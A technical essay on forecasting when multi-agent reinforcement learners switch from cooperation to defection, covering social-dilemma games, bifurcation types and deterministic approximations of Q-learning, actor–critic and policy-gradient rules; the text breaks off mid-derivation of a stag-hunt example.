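# Predicting when multi-agent learners tip from cooperation to defection: what learning dynamics theory can and cannot forecast

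## The prediction problem and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of software agents that learn by trial and error while other agents are also learning. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The agents' interests often partly conflict. All of them do better if all cooperate, yet each can gain by leaving the effort to the others. Researchers call this a social dilemma, and they call the selfish choice defection. In simulations, agents in a social dilemma sometimes end up cooperating and sometimes defecting. The outcome can depend on numbers that a programmer fixes before training, such as how often the agents experiment or how much weight they give to future reward.

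The practical question is whether someone who knows the game, the learning rule and these numbers can predict where cooperation gives way to defection. Simulation can answer it, but takes a lot of computation. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, mapped the boundary for just two agents with two actions each. To check their map, they simulated 13,680 combinations of parameters, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each. The alternative is a deterministic approximation, an equation that describes how learning proceeds when the randomness is averaged out. An analyst can work out the equation's long-run behaviour and find the parameter values at which it changes.

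The question also matters for AI safety. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of hazards for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors. They argue that small external changes, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly shift the behaviour of a whole system. Formally, they write, such a shift corresponds to a bifurcation, which is a change in the number, type or stability of a system's long-run states as a parameter passes a critical value. If they are right, we can use a well-developed branch of mathematics to work out where to look for these shifts. They concede that the work so far has mostly concerned small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

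### Three games

Most of the theory uses games with two agents and two actions, cooperate and defect. The table gives one agent's payoff for each of the four combinations of actions.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
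| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | One cooperates and the other defects (either way round) |

A pure equilibrium is a pair of definite actions from which neither agent gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium, although both agents would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection. The payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator is called the temptation. If the temptation drops below the reward for mutual cooperation, the game becomes a stag hunt, and each agent keeps cooperating as long as it expects the other to. In the snowdrift game, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents, so an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating.

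Lasting cooperation therefore needs a different explanation in each game. In a stag hunt, the learners only have to find the better of two equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, something outside the payoff table has to sustain cooperation, such as memory of earlier rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that learners in a prisoner's dilemma may still behave as if they were in a stag hunt when the payoff for mutual cooperation is almost as high as the temptation payoff, because they have only estimates of what their actions are worth.

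### How the agents learn

Independent learners are agents that each run a single-agent learning rule and treat the others as part of the environment. The standard rule is Q-learning. An agent keeps a score Q(a) for every action a, an estimate of the reward that follows from taking it. After choosing action a and receiving reward r, the agent updates that one score:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

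Here max Q is the agent's highest current score. The bracket is the reward the agent just received, plus what it expects to earn from then on, minus its previous estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference that one update adds to the score. With α = 0.01, γ = 0 and a starting score of zero, an agent that defects and earns 5 raises its score for defection to 0.05 and leaves its score for cooperation unchanged.

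When agents can observe a situation, or state, they keep a separate score for every action in every state. For example, if the state is what both agents did in the previous round, there are four states and 16 ways to assign one preferred action to every state.

The scores still have to become actions. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses, and two rules for computing it dominate the literature. Under Boltzmann choice, an agent with two actions cooperates with probability

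1 / (1 + exp[(Q(defect) − Q(cooperate)) / T])

where T is the temperature. If defection leads by one point, the agent cooperates 27% of the time at T = 1, about 3% of the time at T = 0.3, and 48% of the time at T = 10. Under ε-greedy choice, the agent usually takes the action with the higher score, however small the lead, and with probability ε picks at random. A random pick between two actions lands on the better-rated one half the time, so the agent takes the lower-rated action with probability ε/2.

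| Symbol | Name | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| α | Learning rate | How far one update moves an agent's estimates |
| γ | Discount factor | The weight, between 0 and 1, on reward one step later |
| T | Temperature | How even Boltzmann choices are; a higher T makes them more even |
| ε | Exploration rate | How often an ε-greedy agent departs from the action it rates best |
| λ | Memory-loss rate | How fast past payoffs fade from an agent's scores |

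Papers differ in their notation, and a careless reader can get a threshold wrong as a result. For example, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses α for memory loss. Some papers, including Meylahn and Schäfer's, multiply every reward by 1 − γ to keep the scores on the scale of the payoffs. With γ = 0.8, this shrinks all scores to a fifth of their size, so a Boltzmann agent at T = 1 on the original scale behaves like one at T = 0.2 on the new one.

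A game without states has no future situation to plan for, so some authors set the discount factor γ to zero. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, keep γ and interpret it as the agent's belief about the probability that the game will continue.

### Fixed points, stability and basins

The stag hunt is enough to show how an equation yields a forecast. Suppose that both agents cooperate with the same probability x. Cooperating then earns 3x on average and defecting earns x + 1, so cooperation has the advantage when x is above one half. The replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average, give

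dx/dt = x (1 − x)(2x − 1)

A fixed point is a state at which change stops. This equation has fixed points at x = 0 (full defection), x = 1/2 and x = 1 (full cooperation). The points at 0 and 1 are stable because small disturbances from them die out. The point at 1/2 is unstable because the right-hand side is positive just above it and negative just below it, so x keeps moving away after a small disturbance in either direction.

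Eigenvalues give a numerical version of this test. With a single variable, the eigenvalue at a fixed point is the slope of the right-hand side there. It is −1 at both ends, where disturbances shrink, and +1/2 in the middle, where they grow. With more variables, there are more eigenvalues, each describing how fast a disturbance grows or shrinks in one direction. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. If learning advances in discrete steps, an eigenvalue is instead the factor that multiplies a disturbance at each step, and the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

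An attractor is a state, cycle or more complicated set that draws in nearby learning paths. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. In the example, the basin of full cooperation lies above one half and the basin of full defection lies below it. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the same two basins for a range of parameter values, separated by an unstable point at one half.

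When the two agents may differ, the border between basins becomes a curve, and learning near it can appear to have converged when it hasn't. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) follows two learning paths that began almost on the border. Both seemed to have converged after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200 further steps before moving to very different outcomes.

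As the temptation b increases, the unstable point, at 1/(4 − b), moves from one half at b = 2 to two thirds at b = 2.5, and reaches full cooperation at b = 3. There the two points meet and exchange stability (a transcritical bifurcation). For any larger b, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which every mixed start ends in defection. Between b = 2 and b = 3, the chance that a random start leads to cooperation falls steadily from one half to zero, but each run still ends in either full cooperation or full defection. Average cooperation can therefore change smoothly with b even though the outcome of an individual run changes abruptly.

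### Types of bifurcation

Exploration adds a second parameter. If two Boltzmann Q-learners play this stag hunt with γ = 0, their learning can come to rest only at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a state in which each agent's Boltzmann choice is consistent with the payoffs that the other's choices produce. With equal policies the condition is

ln[x / (1 − x)] = [(4 − b)x − 1] / T

A plot of the solutions against T is a bifurcation diagram. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) contains such diagrams for Boltzmann Q-learning in coordination games, which include the stag hunt. Four types of bifurcation recur in this literature, and the stag hunt produces three of them.

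In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable fixed point move together, merge and vanish. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation* gives the signature as one eigenvalue reaching 0, or 1 in discrete time. With the temptation at 2.5, agents that start from cooperation at a low temperature cooperate a little less as the temperature T rises, down to about 88% of the time at T ≈ 0.16. At that point the cooperative equilibrium disappears, and in the only one left they cooperate about 0.2% of the time. Lowering T again does not bring cooperation back, an effect called hysteresis, because the defecting equilibrium is still stable at low temperatures.

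In a pitchfork bifurcation, one fixed point splits into three. When the temptation is exactly 2, the game favours neither action at x = 1/2, and the only equilibrium above T = 0.5 is an even mix. Below T = 0.5, that mix becomes unstable and two stable equilibria appear, one on the cooperative side and one on the defecting side. A pitchfork depends on this kind of symmetry, and payoffs that favour one side bias the bifurcation towards it. *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2021) covers a prisoner's dilemma in which the bias is towards mutual defection.

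*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) provides a recent case in which theory located a threshold for actual learners. The pitchfork in its gradient equations reappears when independent Q-learners play the same game in groups of three and six, though persistent oscillations obscure part of the pattern. These agents compete for position and don't choose between cooperating and defecting, so the result supports the method more than any particular forecast about cooperation.

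A cusp is the point where two curves of saddle-node bifurcations meet, so finding one requires varying two parameters. Here it lies at b = 2 and T = 0.5. Leonardos and Piliouras found the same shape in two-agent, two-action games when they varied the two agents' exploration separately. Near a cusp, whether the agents jump between states depends on the path the parameters take. Raising the temperature at b = 2.5 makes the agents jump to defection. They reach the same defecting state without a jump if a designer first lowers the temptation below 2, then raises the temperature past 0.5, restores the temptation and cools the system again.

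In a Hopf bifurcation, a stable fixed point becomes unstable and, in the supercritical form, a stable cycle takes its place. Its discrete-time counterpart is the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1. Goll and colleagues found one in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 and α = 0.01. For γ below about 0.75, both agents settle at a cooperation probability of about 23%. Just above that value, unless the agents start exactly alike, their policies cycle indefinitely as each agent adapts to the other.

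These examples suggest that Hammond and colleagues are too quick to equate abrupt shifts with bifurcations. Just below the pitchfork at T = 0.5, the two new equilibria lie close to the old one, so the agents' behaviour changes only gradually. A jump can also occur without a bifurcation, if a disturbance pushes the agents from one basin into another. A forecaster wants to find a parameter value at which a small change moves the learned outcome abruptly. "Tipping point" is a better term for this than "bifurcation", because only some bifurcations have this effect.

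### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Much of the literature calls any of this a phase transition. Barfuss and colleagues list regime shift, bifurcation, tipping element and phase transition as names for the same phenomenon. But "phase transition" is used for at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The term most commonly refers to a bifurcation in a parameter, which requires only two agents rather than a large system. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, reproduce a "phase diagram" that maps outcomes for two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. It shows regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection across values of α and γ.

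Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly, for a change that becomes sharp only as a system grows very large. In a small system, random fluctuations make the change more gradual. Establishing a phase transition therefore requires repeating the experiment at increasing sizes and showing that the change steepens, which few studies of learning agents do. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-learners to reach a shared goal on grids of four sizes and at several densities of agents, and described coordinated, fragile and jammed "phases". Coordination collapses as density rises, but the measure that separates the phases takes its reference points from the 60th percentiles of the experiment's own results, so the boundaries between phases depend partly on how the measure was defined. Yamaguchi's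 more cautious wording, "phase-transition-like", fits the evidence better.

The term also covers a sudden change during a single training run, with every parameter held constant. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network's error on new examples drops rapidly long after its error on the training examples has levelled off. Hammond and colleagues mention it in the same paragraph as bifurcations. But a critical value of γ or T doesn't predict when such a change will happen, and a sudden drop in cooperation halfway through training isn't evidence that a parameter has crossed a critical value.

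### What a usable forecast contains

Anyone who predicts the outcome of learning has to supply four things.

- The threshold, together with the definitions of ε, T and the reward scale behind it. Sometimes the right answer is that there is none. In *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026), cooperation stays between about 0.80 and 0.84 across the whole range of learning and exploration rates from 0 to 1.

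- The outcomes on both sides, and whether the direction of approach matters. Barfuss and colleagues modelled two agents who share a resource that can collapse. Below γ = 0.7 every start led to full defection, and above 0.85 every start led to full cooperation. In between, both were stable. When the authors changed γ slowly during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83 on the way up and back to defection at 0.7 on the way down.

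- The time that the agents need to get there. Goll and colleagues show a run of the prisoner's dilemma in which both agents appear to have settled on cooperation, until after about two million steps it breaks down with no change of parameter. This is a metastable phase, a long-lasting pattern that only looks final. The opposite mistake is possible too. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), a simulated population near its critical temptation falls into almost complete defection before cooperation recovers, and an experimenter who stopped early would record the wrong result.

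- The chance of each outcome. Where two attractors coexist, the relative size of their basins gives the odds for a random start. Learners that never stop exploring may move between outcomes for ever, which is why Meylahn and Schäfer forecast the share of time spent cooperating. According to Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, noisy learners spend most of their time near the stable fixed points of the deterministic equation, provided that the noise is weak and those points are isolated. How they divide that time among several stable points depends on the noise, which the equation leaves out.

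## Turning a learning rule into an equation

Forecasts like these start from a deterministic approximation, and each learning rule has its own. The derivations share one idea, which is to hold every agent's policy fixed, calculate the average change that the next update would make, and let the policies (or the scores behind them) move at that average rate. The rules differ in what an agent updates and how often, and these differences determine which parameters can produce a tipping point.

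x(a) is the probability that an agent takes action a, and R(a) is its expected payoff from a, given the other agents' current policies. The agent's average payoff is R̄ = Σ x(b)R(b), summed over all its actions b. When the two actions are cooperate and defect, x stands for the probability of cooperating, and Δ is the expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting. If the other agent cooperates with probability y, Δ is −(1 + y) in the prisoner's dilemma and 2y − 1 in the stag hunt.

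### Cross learning and the replicator dynamics

Cross learning is the simplest rule because the agent keeps no scores, only a policy. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent sets

x(a) ← x(a) + α r [1 − x(a)]

x(b) ← x(b) − α r x(b) for every other action b

Action a gains probability when the agent takes it, which happens with probability x(a), and loses probability when the agent takes something else. The expected change in one round is therefore

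α x(a) R(a) [1 − x(a)] − α x(a) Σ x(b)R(b), summed over b ≠ a

Both parts contain α x(a), and collecting them leaves α x(a)[R(a) − R̄]. If one unit of time stands for 1/α rounds, and α is small, this becomes

dx(a)/dt = x(a) [R(a) − R̄]

These are the replicator dynamics, which for two actions are dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, credit the result to Börgers and Sarin (1997) and trace two separate research communities back to it, in statistical physics and machine learning.

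The equation keeps the average change in x per round and drops the much larger scatter around it. For example, in the stag hunt with payoffs divided by 3, when both agents cooperate with probability 0.6 and α = 0.01, mutual cooperation raises an agent's x by 0.004. Defecting against a cooperator lowers x by 0.004, and mutual defection lowers it by 0.002. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to a rise of only 0.00016.

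### Boltzmann Q-learning and the pull towards even choices

A Q-learner has scores as well as a policy, so the derivation needs an extra step. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, set it out for a game without states and with γ = 0. They suppose that an agent plays for a short interval, averages the payoff of each action over that interval, and then updates every score at once. As the interval shrinks, the scores follow

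dQ(a)/dt = α [R(a) − Q(a)]

Under Boltzmann choice, x(a) is proportional to exp[Q(a)/T]. Differentiating this gives

dx(a)/dt = [x(a)/T] [dQ(a)/dt − Σ x(b) dQ(b)/dt]

An action thus gains probability when its score rises faster than the average score. To remove the scores from the equation, take the logarithm of the Boltzmann rule: Q(a) equals T ln x(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action and so cancels. With time in units of T/α rounds, the result is

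dx(a)/dt = x(a) { R(a) − R̄ − T [ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)] }

or, for two actions,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [Δ − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The payoff part is the replicator term. The rest is an entropy term, which pushes x toward one half. Entropy measures how even a policy is. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the whole equation is the replicator dynamics of a modified game, in which each agent's payoff also includes T times the entropy of its own policy.

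At an interior fixed point, where every action has some probability, the term in curly brackets must be zero for every action. R(a) − T ln x(a) is then the same for all actions, so x(a) is proportional to exp[R(a)/T] and the fixed point is a QRE. Pure policies are also fixed points, but they are unstable because the logarithmic term grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1, which pushes the agent back towards mixing.

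Kianercy and Galstyan also rule out cycles for two agents with two actions each. In terms of v = ln(x/(1 − x)), the equation becomes dv/dt = Δ − Tv, where Δ depends only on the other agent. The area of any patch of starting points therefore shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. The area inside a closed loop would have to stay constant, so no such loop can exist and every path must end at a QRE. They believe that the cycles in an earlier report were actually slow convergence.

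Restoring the discount factor γ has no effect in a game without states, because γ max Q adds the same amount to every action's score and Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between scores. The equation therefore can't reproduce the cycles that Goll and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma at high γ, with agents that update only the action they have just taken.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, started from a slightly different learner. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts reached the same equation independently in 2003. In Sato and Crutchfield's model, an agent adds up its payoffs and lets old ones fade at the memory-loss rate λ:

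Q(a) ← Q(a) + r − λ Q(a)

It then chooses a with probability proportional to exp[βQ(a)], where β is its sensitivity to the scores. The same steps as before lead to

dx(a)/dt = x(a) { β [R(a) − R̄] − λ [ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)] }

Here the ratio λ/β acts as the temperature. With perfect memory (λ = 0), the entropy term disappears, leaving the replicator dynamics.

Leonardos and Piliouras use Sato and Crutchfield's equation, but the derivation in their appendix starts from the ordinary Q-learning update, in which the learning rate multiplies the payoff as well as the old score. The payoff term should then carry the same factor, which makes the temperature 1/β rather than λ/β. Their results hold as statements about the ratio. But converting a threshold into a value of β for a program with a learning rate of 0.01 gives answers that differ by a factor of 100, depending on which update the program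 uses.

### Large batches and games with several states

Memory of earlier rounds, or a shared resource that can collapse, gives a game several states, and the equations so far cover only one. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths extended the method by changing when the agents learn. Their agents play a batch of B rounds with fixed policies. For each action in each state, they average the bracket of the Q-learning update, known as the temporal-difference error, and then update once. (The batch resembles experience replay, in which a deep network trains on stored past rounds.)

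The authors then let B go to infinity. An average over sampled rounds becomes an average over probabilities: those of the other agents' actions and of the next state. The agents' rough estimates of future reward also give way to the true values under the current policies. These values solve a set of linear equations, one for each state s:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × (average reward in s) + γ × (average V of the next state)

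The method requires play to keep returning to every state, so it excludes games with states that agents can never leave. Solving the linear equations exactly also becomes impractical when there are very many states.

Since adding αδ to a score multiplies the corresponding Boltzmann weight by exp(αδ/T), the update of the policy is

x(s,a) ← x(s,a) exp[α δ(s,a)/T] / Σ x(s,b) exp[α δ(s,b)/T]

For Q-learning, the averaged error is

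δ(s,a) = (1 − γ) R(s,a) + γ × (average best score in the next state) − T ln x(s,a)

The last term is the old score, rewritten as before. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that looks ahead to the action the agent will actually take, so its equation uses the average score under the current policy where Q-learning uses the best score. Actor–critic learning stores preferences over actions (the actor) separately from the values of states (the critic). It looks ahead as SARSA does, but its equation lacks the term −T ln x(s,a), which pulls the policy towards choosing all actions equally often.

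That missing term can change the outcome. Barfuss and colleagues compared the three rules in a two-state version of matching pennies, a game that one agent wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. With γ = 0.1, T = 0.2 and α = 0.02, the agents' strategies settled on an even mix of the two actions in about 600 steps under the Q-learning and SARSA equations, but moved chaotically under the actor–critic equation.

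With a single state and a small α, the batch equation for Q-learning reduces to the Boltzmann equation, except that 1 − γ multiplies the payoffs. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 at a fixed T therefore moves the fixed points exactly as a tenfold increase in T would. If cooperation collapses as γ rises in an experiment that uses this convention, the cause may be a threshold in exploration.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a continuous-time equation for actor–critic learning. The equation holds when the critic learns slowly and the actor learns much more slowly still, so that the critic's values are always up to date. The policy in each state then follows the replicator dynamics, with an action's expected discounted return in place of its immediate payoff.

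### ε-greedy choice and the jump at equal scores

An ε-greedy policy cannot serve as the variable of an equation. With two actions, the agent cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2 or ε/2, depending on which score is higher, and with nothing in between except at a tie. The equation has to follow the scores:

dQ(a)/dt = α x(a) [R(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

The factor x(a) appears because the agent updates an action's score only when it takes that action. As long as each agent's preferred action stays the same, every x(a) and R(a) is constant, so the equation is linear. When two scores cross, the policies jump, which abruptly changes the direction of motion.

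In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, if both agents have the same scores, each action's score moves towards a target at a rate that depends on how often the agents take that action.

| Action that both agents prefer | Score for cooperation | Score for defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Towards 2.85, at rate 0.95α | Towards 4.80, at rate 0.05α |
| Defect | Towards 0.15, at rate 0.05α | Towards 1.20, at rate 0.95α |

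Suppose both scores are close to 2.8. If cooperation is slightly ahead, its score climbs at 0.0475α. The score for defection climbs faster, at 0.1α, because the rare experiments with defection yield such high payoffs, and it soon overtakes the score for cooperation. But then both agents defect, their payoffs drop, and the score for defection falls at 1.52α until cooperation leads again. The scores move toward the boundary from both sides, so the path can't leave it and slides along it.

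*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) handles this with a method due to the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, which mixes the two directions of motion in the one proportion that cancels any movement off the boundary. The path then slides along the boundary. At a score of 2.8, the gap between the scores closes at 0.0525α from the cooperative side and at 1.3875α from the defecting side, so the agents must prefer cooperation about 96% of the time to stay on the boundary. The slide can end at a resting point where they cooperate most of the time, even though defection is always worth more. Sliding happens only where the scores are above about 2.74. Between 1.26 and 2.74, motion on both sides points towards cooperation, so the path crosses the boundary. Below 1.26, motion on both sides points away from the boundary.

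Earlier work on this rule is less dependable than its citations suggest. Kianercy and Galstyan credit Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) with fully classifying ε-greedy Q-learning for two agents and two actions. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Wunder, Littman and Babes noticed the problem of equal scores but left its analysis to simulations, and their approximation contradicts one that Gomes and Kowalczyk had proposed a year earlier.

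Geng and colleagues generalise the equation to batches. In place of x(a), they have the probability that the action occurs at least once in a batch of B rounds, which for a game without states is

1 − [1 − x(a)]^B

With ε = 0.1, the less preferred action has x(a) = 0.05. Its score moves at 5% of full speed when B = 1 and at 96% when B = 64. Only the speeds change, so any fixed point inside a region stays where it was, but slides depend on the speeds. In the example above, a batch of 64 is enough to turn the motion on both sides of the boundary towards defection over the whole range of payoffs, so the slide disappears. Batch size can therefore determine whether agents cooperate, even without randomness.

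### Softmax policy gradient is not the replicator dynamics

Policy-gradient methods underlie much of deep reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, an agent keeps a preference θ(a) for each action and takes a with probability proportional to exp θ(a), a formula known as softmax. It adjusts the preferences in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. Raising θ(a) slightly increases x(a) by x(a)[1 − x(a)] per unit and reduces every other x(b) by x(a)x(b) per unit. The slope of the average payoff is therefore x(a)[R(a) − R̄], and

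dθ(a)/dt = x(a) [R(a) − R̄]

The right-hand side is that of the replicator dynamics, but the left-hand side is a preference and not a probability. Converting one into the other brings in a second factor, as it did for Q-learning:

dx(a)/dt = x(a) [dθ(a)/dt − Σ x(b) dθ(b)/dt]

With two actions, the preference for cooperation changes at x(1 − x)Δ and the preference for defection at −x(1 − x)Δ. Their difference is 2x(1 − x)Δ, so

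dx/dt = x(1 − x) × 2x(1 − x)Δ = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ

Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of cooperating, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)Δ, where Δ is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting. Under the policy gradient, the rate is 2x(1 − x) times that, which is half as fast for an even mix and about one fiftieth as fast when the agent cooperates 1% of the time. If Δ stays at 1, cooperation takes 4.6 units of time to rise from 1% to 50% under the replicator dynamics and 54 under the policy gradient.

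*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how this slowness hurts an agent playing matching pennies. The opponent chooses heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the agent has almost stopped playing tails, and the small probability slows its return. With a third action that always loses, the agent's shortfall against the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, a discrete-time equivalent of the replicator dynamics, stays constant.

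The two equations have the same fixed points, at x = 0, at x = 1 and wherever Δ = 0. If the agents always share one policy, the equations also have the same basins, because the positive factor between them changes the speed of learning but not its direction. If the agents have different policies, the basins can differ. For example, in the stag hunt with the temptation at 2.5, when one agent starts at 90% cooperation and the other at 30%, the first begins to cooperate less and the second begins to cooperate more, so the outcome depends on which moves faster. Under the replicator dynamics, both end in defection. Under the policy gradient, the first agent moves very slowly because its policy is close to deterministic, so the second catches up and both end in cooperation. With the first agent starting at 90%, the border between the basins lies at 35% for the second agent under the replicator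 dynamics and at 26% under the policy gradient.

The equations also differ when two actions are equally good. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a softmax mixture of fixed behaviours. They prove that if several behaviours are tied for best and one starts out more probable than the others, the policy gradient keeps widening its lead. They note that their equation resembles the replicator equation but does not reproduce it.

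Other papers describe the relationship more loosely. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) correctly observe that the policy gradient changes preferences by the same formula that the replicator dynamics use to change probabilities, but add that each policy-gradient agent can be seen as an evolving population. Read literally, that would give the agent the wrong speeds and, in a game like the one above, the wrong outcome. In one theorem, Hennes and colleagues describe the softmax policy gradient as a discrete-step approximation to the replicator dynamics, which holds only in the sense that each step is meant to move the policy towards a replicator target.

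Removing the extra factor x(a), so that dθ(a)/dt = R(a) − R̄, makes the match exact. Hennes and colleagues' algorithm, neural replicator dynamics, does this. The natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the preferences, has the same effect. The match is exact for an agent that has one state, has a separate preference for each action and knows every action's payoff. In a neural network, the algorithm applies the natural gradient only at the final softmax layer and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, so the exact result no longer applies.

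The correction also makes updates much noisier when agents learn from sampled actions. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it chose must divide that payoff by the probability of choosing the action, to make up for the rounds in which it chose something else. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the factor x(a) in the ordinary policy gradient cancels this division. Without that factor, the payoff from an action with a probability of 1% is multiplied by 100.

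Algorithms called "actor–critic" differ in the same way. In the versions used by Barfuss and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, the actor follows replicator-like equations. An actor that follows the ordinary softmax gradient has the extra factor, so a forecaster has to look at the update itself.

### What small learning rates guarantee

Stochastic approximation, a branch of probability theory, justifies replacing a random process with its average. Banchio and Mantegazza prove one such result for a broad class of learners. They let the agents play n times as often and divide every update by n. For any fixed tolerance and stretch of rescaled time (α times the number of rounds), the probability that the learners ever stray from the equation's path by more than the tolerance within that stretch falls to zero as n grows. The proof uses a theorem that Thomas Kurtz published in 1970 and relies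 on the same reasoning as the law of large numbers, that the randomness in many small steps largely cancels and leaves their average.

The random error falls with the square root of α, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds over the same span of rescaled time. For the Cross learners introduced at the beginning, the initial drift would raise cooperation by 0.064 over four units of rescaled time. At α = 0.01, that takes 400 rounds, and the accumulated randomness is typically as large as the drift. At α = 0.001, it takes 4,000 rounds, and the randomness shrinks to 0.020. At α = 0.0001, it takes 40,000 rounds, and the randomness is about 0.006.

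Agents that start near the border between two basins are especially hard to predict, because a small error can put them on the wrong side. The theorem also doesn't cover the very long run. In a stag hunt, the equation keeps every path in the basin where it began, but real agents that play and explore for ever will eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to carry them into the other basin. Letting α go to zero and then time go to infinity can therefore give a different answer from taking the limits in the opposite order.

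The theorem also requires the update and the policy to change smoothly, but an ε-greedy agent's policy jumps where it rates two actions equally. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore apply the theorem within each region where the policy is smooth, and join the solutions with Filippov's method. In their simulations at α = 0.05, agents cooperated for close to the share of time that the sliding solution gives. But their main results assume that both agents start with identical scores. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) objects that the equation can misrepresent learning whenever α stays above zero, and that it keeps agents identical forever if they start that way. Real agents experiment in different rounds, so their scores drift apart.

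Large batches are the other way to remove the randomness, and they do so at any learning rate α. The resulting discrete equation still contains α, which can change the outcome. In a continuous-time equation, a learning rate that all agents share only sets the speed, so the equation cannot have a tipping point in α. If the agents have different learning rates, the ratio between them remains in the equation and can move the border between basins.

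The table lists what each algorithm reduces to, assuming all agents use the same settings. Equations in x apply to games with two actions and no states.

| Learner | Deterministic approximation | Parameters that can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ | None (α sets the speed) |
| Boltzmann Q-learning, every action updated | dx/dt = x(1 − x)[Δ − T ln(x/(1 − x))] | T (γ cancels; α/T sets the speed) |
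| Boltzmann choice with fading memory | dx/dt = x(1 − x)[βΔ − λ ln(x/(1 − x))] | λ/β |
| Batch Q-learning or SARSA, several states | x(s,a) multiplied by exp[αδ(s,a)/T], then normalised | α, γ, T |
| Batch actor–critic, several states | The same, without −T ln x(s,a) in δ | γ, α/T |
| ε-greedy Q-learning | dQ(a)/dt = αx(a)[R(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)], with a jump at equal scores | ε, γ, and the batch size if above 1 |
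| Softmax policy gradient | dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ | None (α sets the speed) |
| Natural policy gradient; neural replicator dynamics with one preference per action | dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ | None (α sets the speed) |

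## Finding the exploration level at which cooperation collapses

In a game with two actions and no states, the temperature T is the only learning parameter that can change where two identical Boltzmann Q-learners end up. To forecast a collapse of cooperation, an analyst finds every quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at each temperature, checks which are stable, and looks for a temperature at which the cooperative one disappears. For a symmetric game, this takes a few lines of algebra.

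### A stag hunt that tips

Leonardos and Piliouras use a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1.5, defecting against a cooperator pays 2 and cooperating against a defector pays 0. The stag hunt in the opening table is the same except that mutual defection pays 1. Cooperation is therefore riskier in Leonardos and Piliouras's game, where it is worthwhile only if the other agent cooperates more than 60% of the time.

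If both agents cooperate with probability x, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 2x + 1.5(1 − x). The advantage of cooperating is 2.5x − 1.5, and a QRE satisfies

T ln[x/(1 − x)] = 2.5x − 1.5

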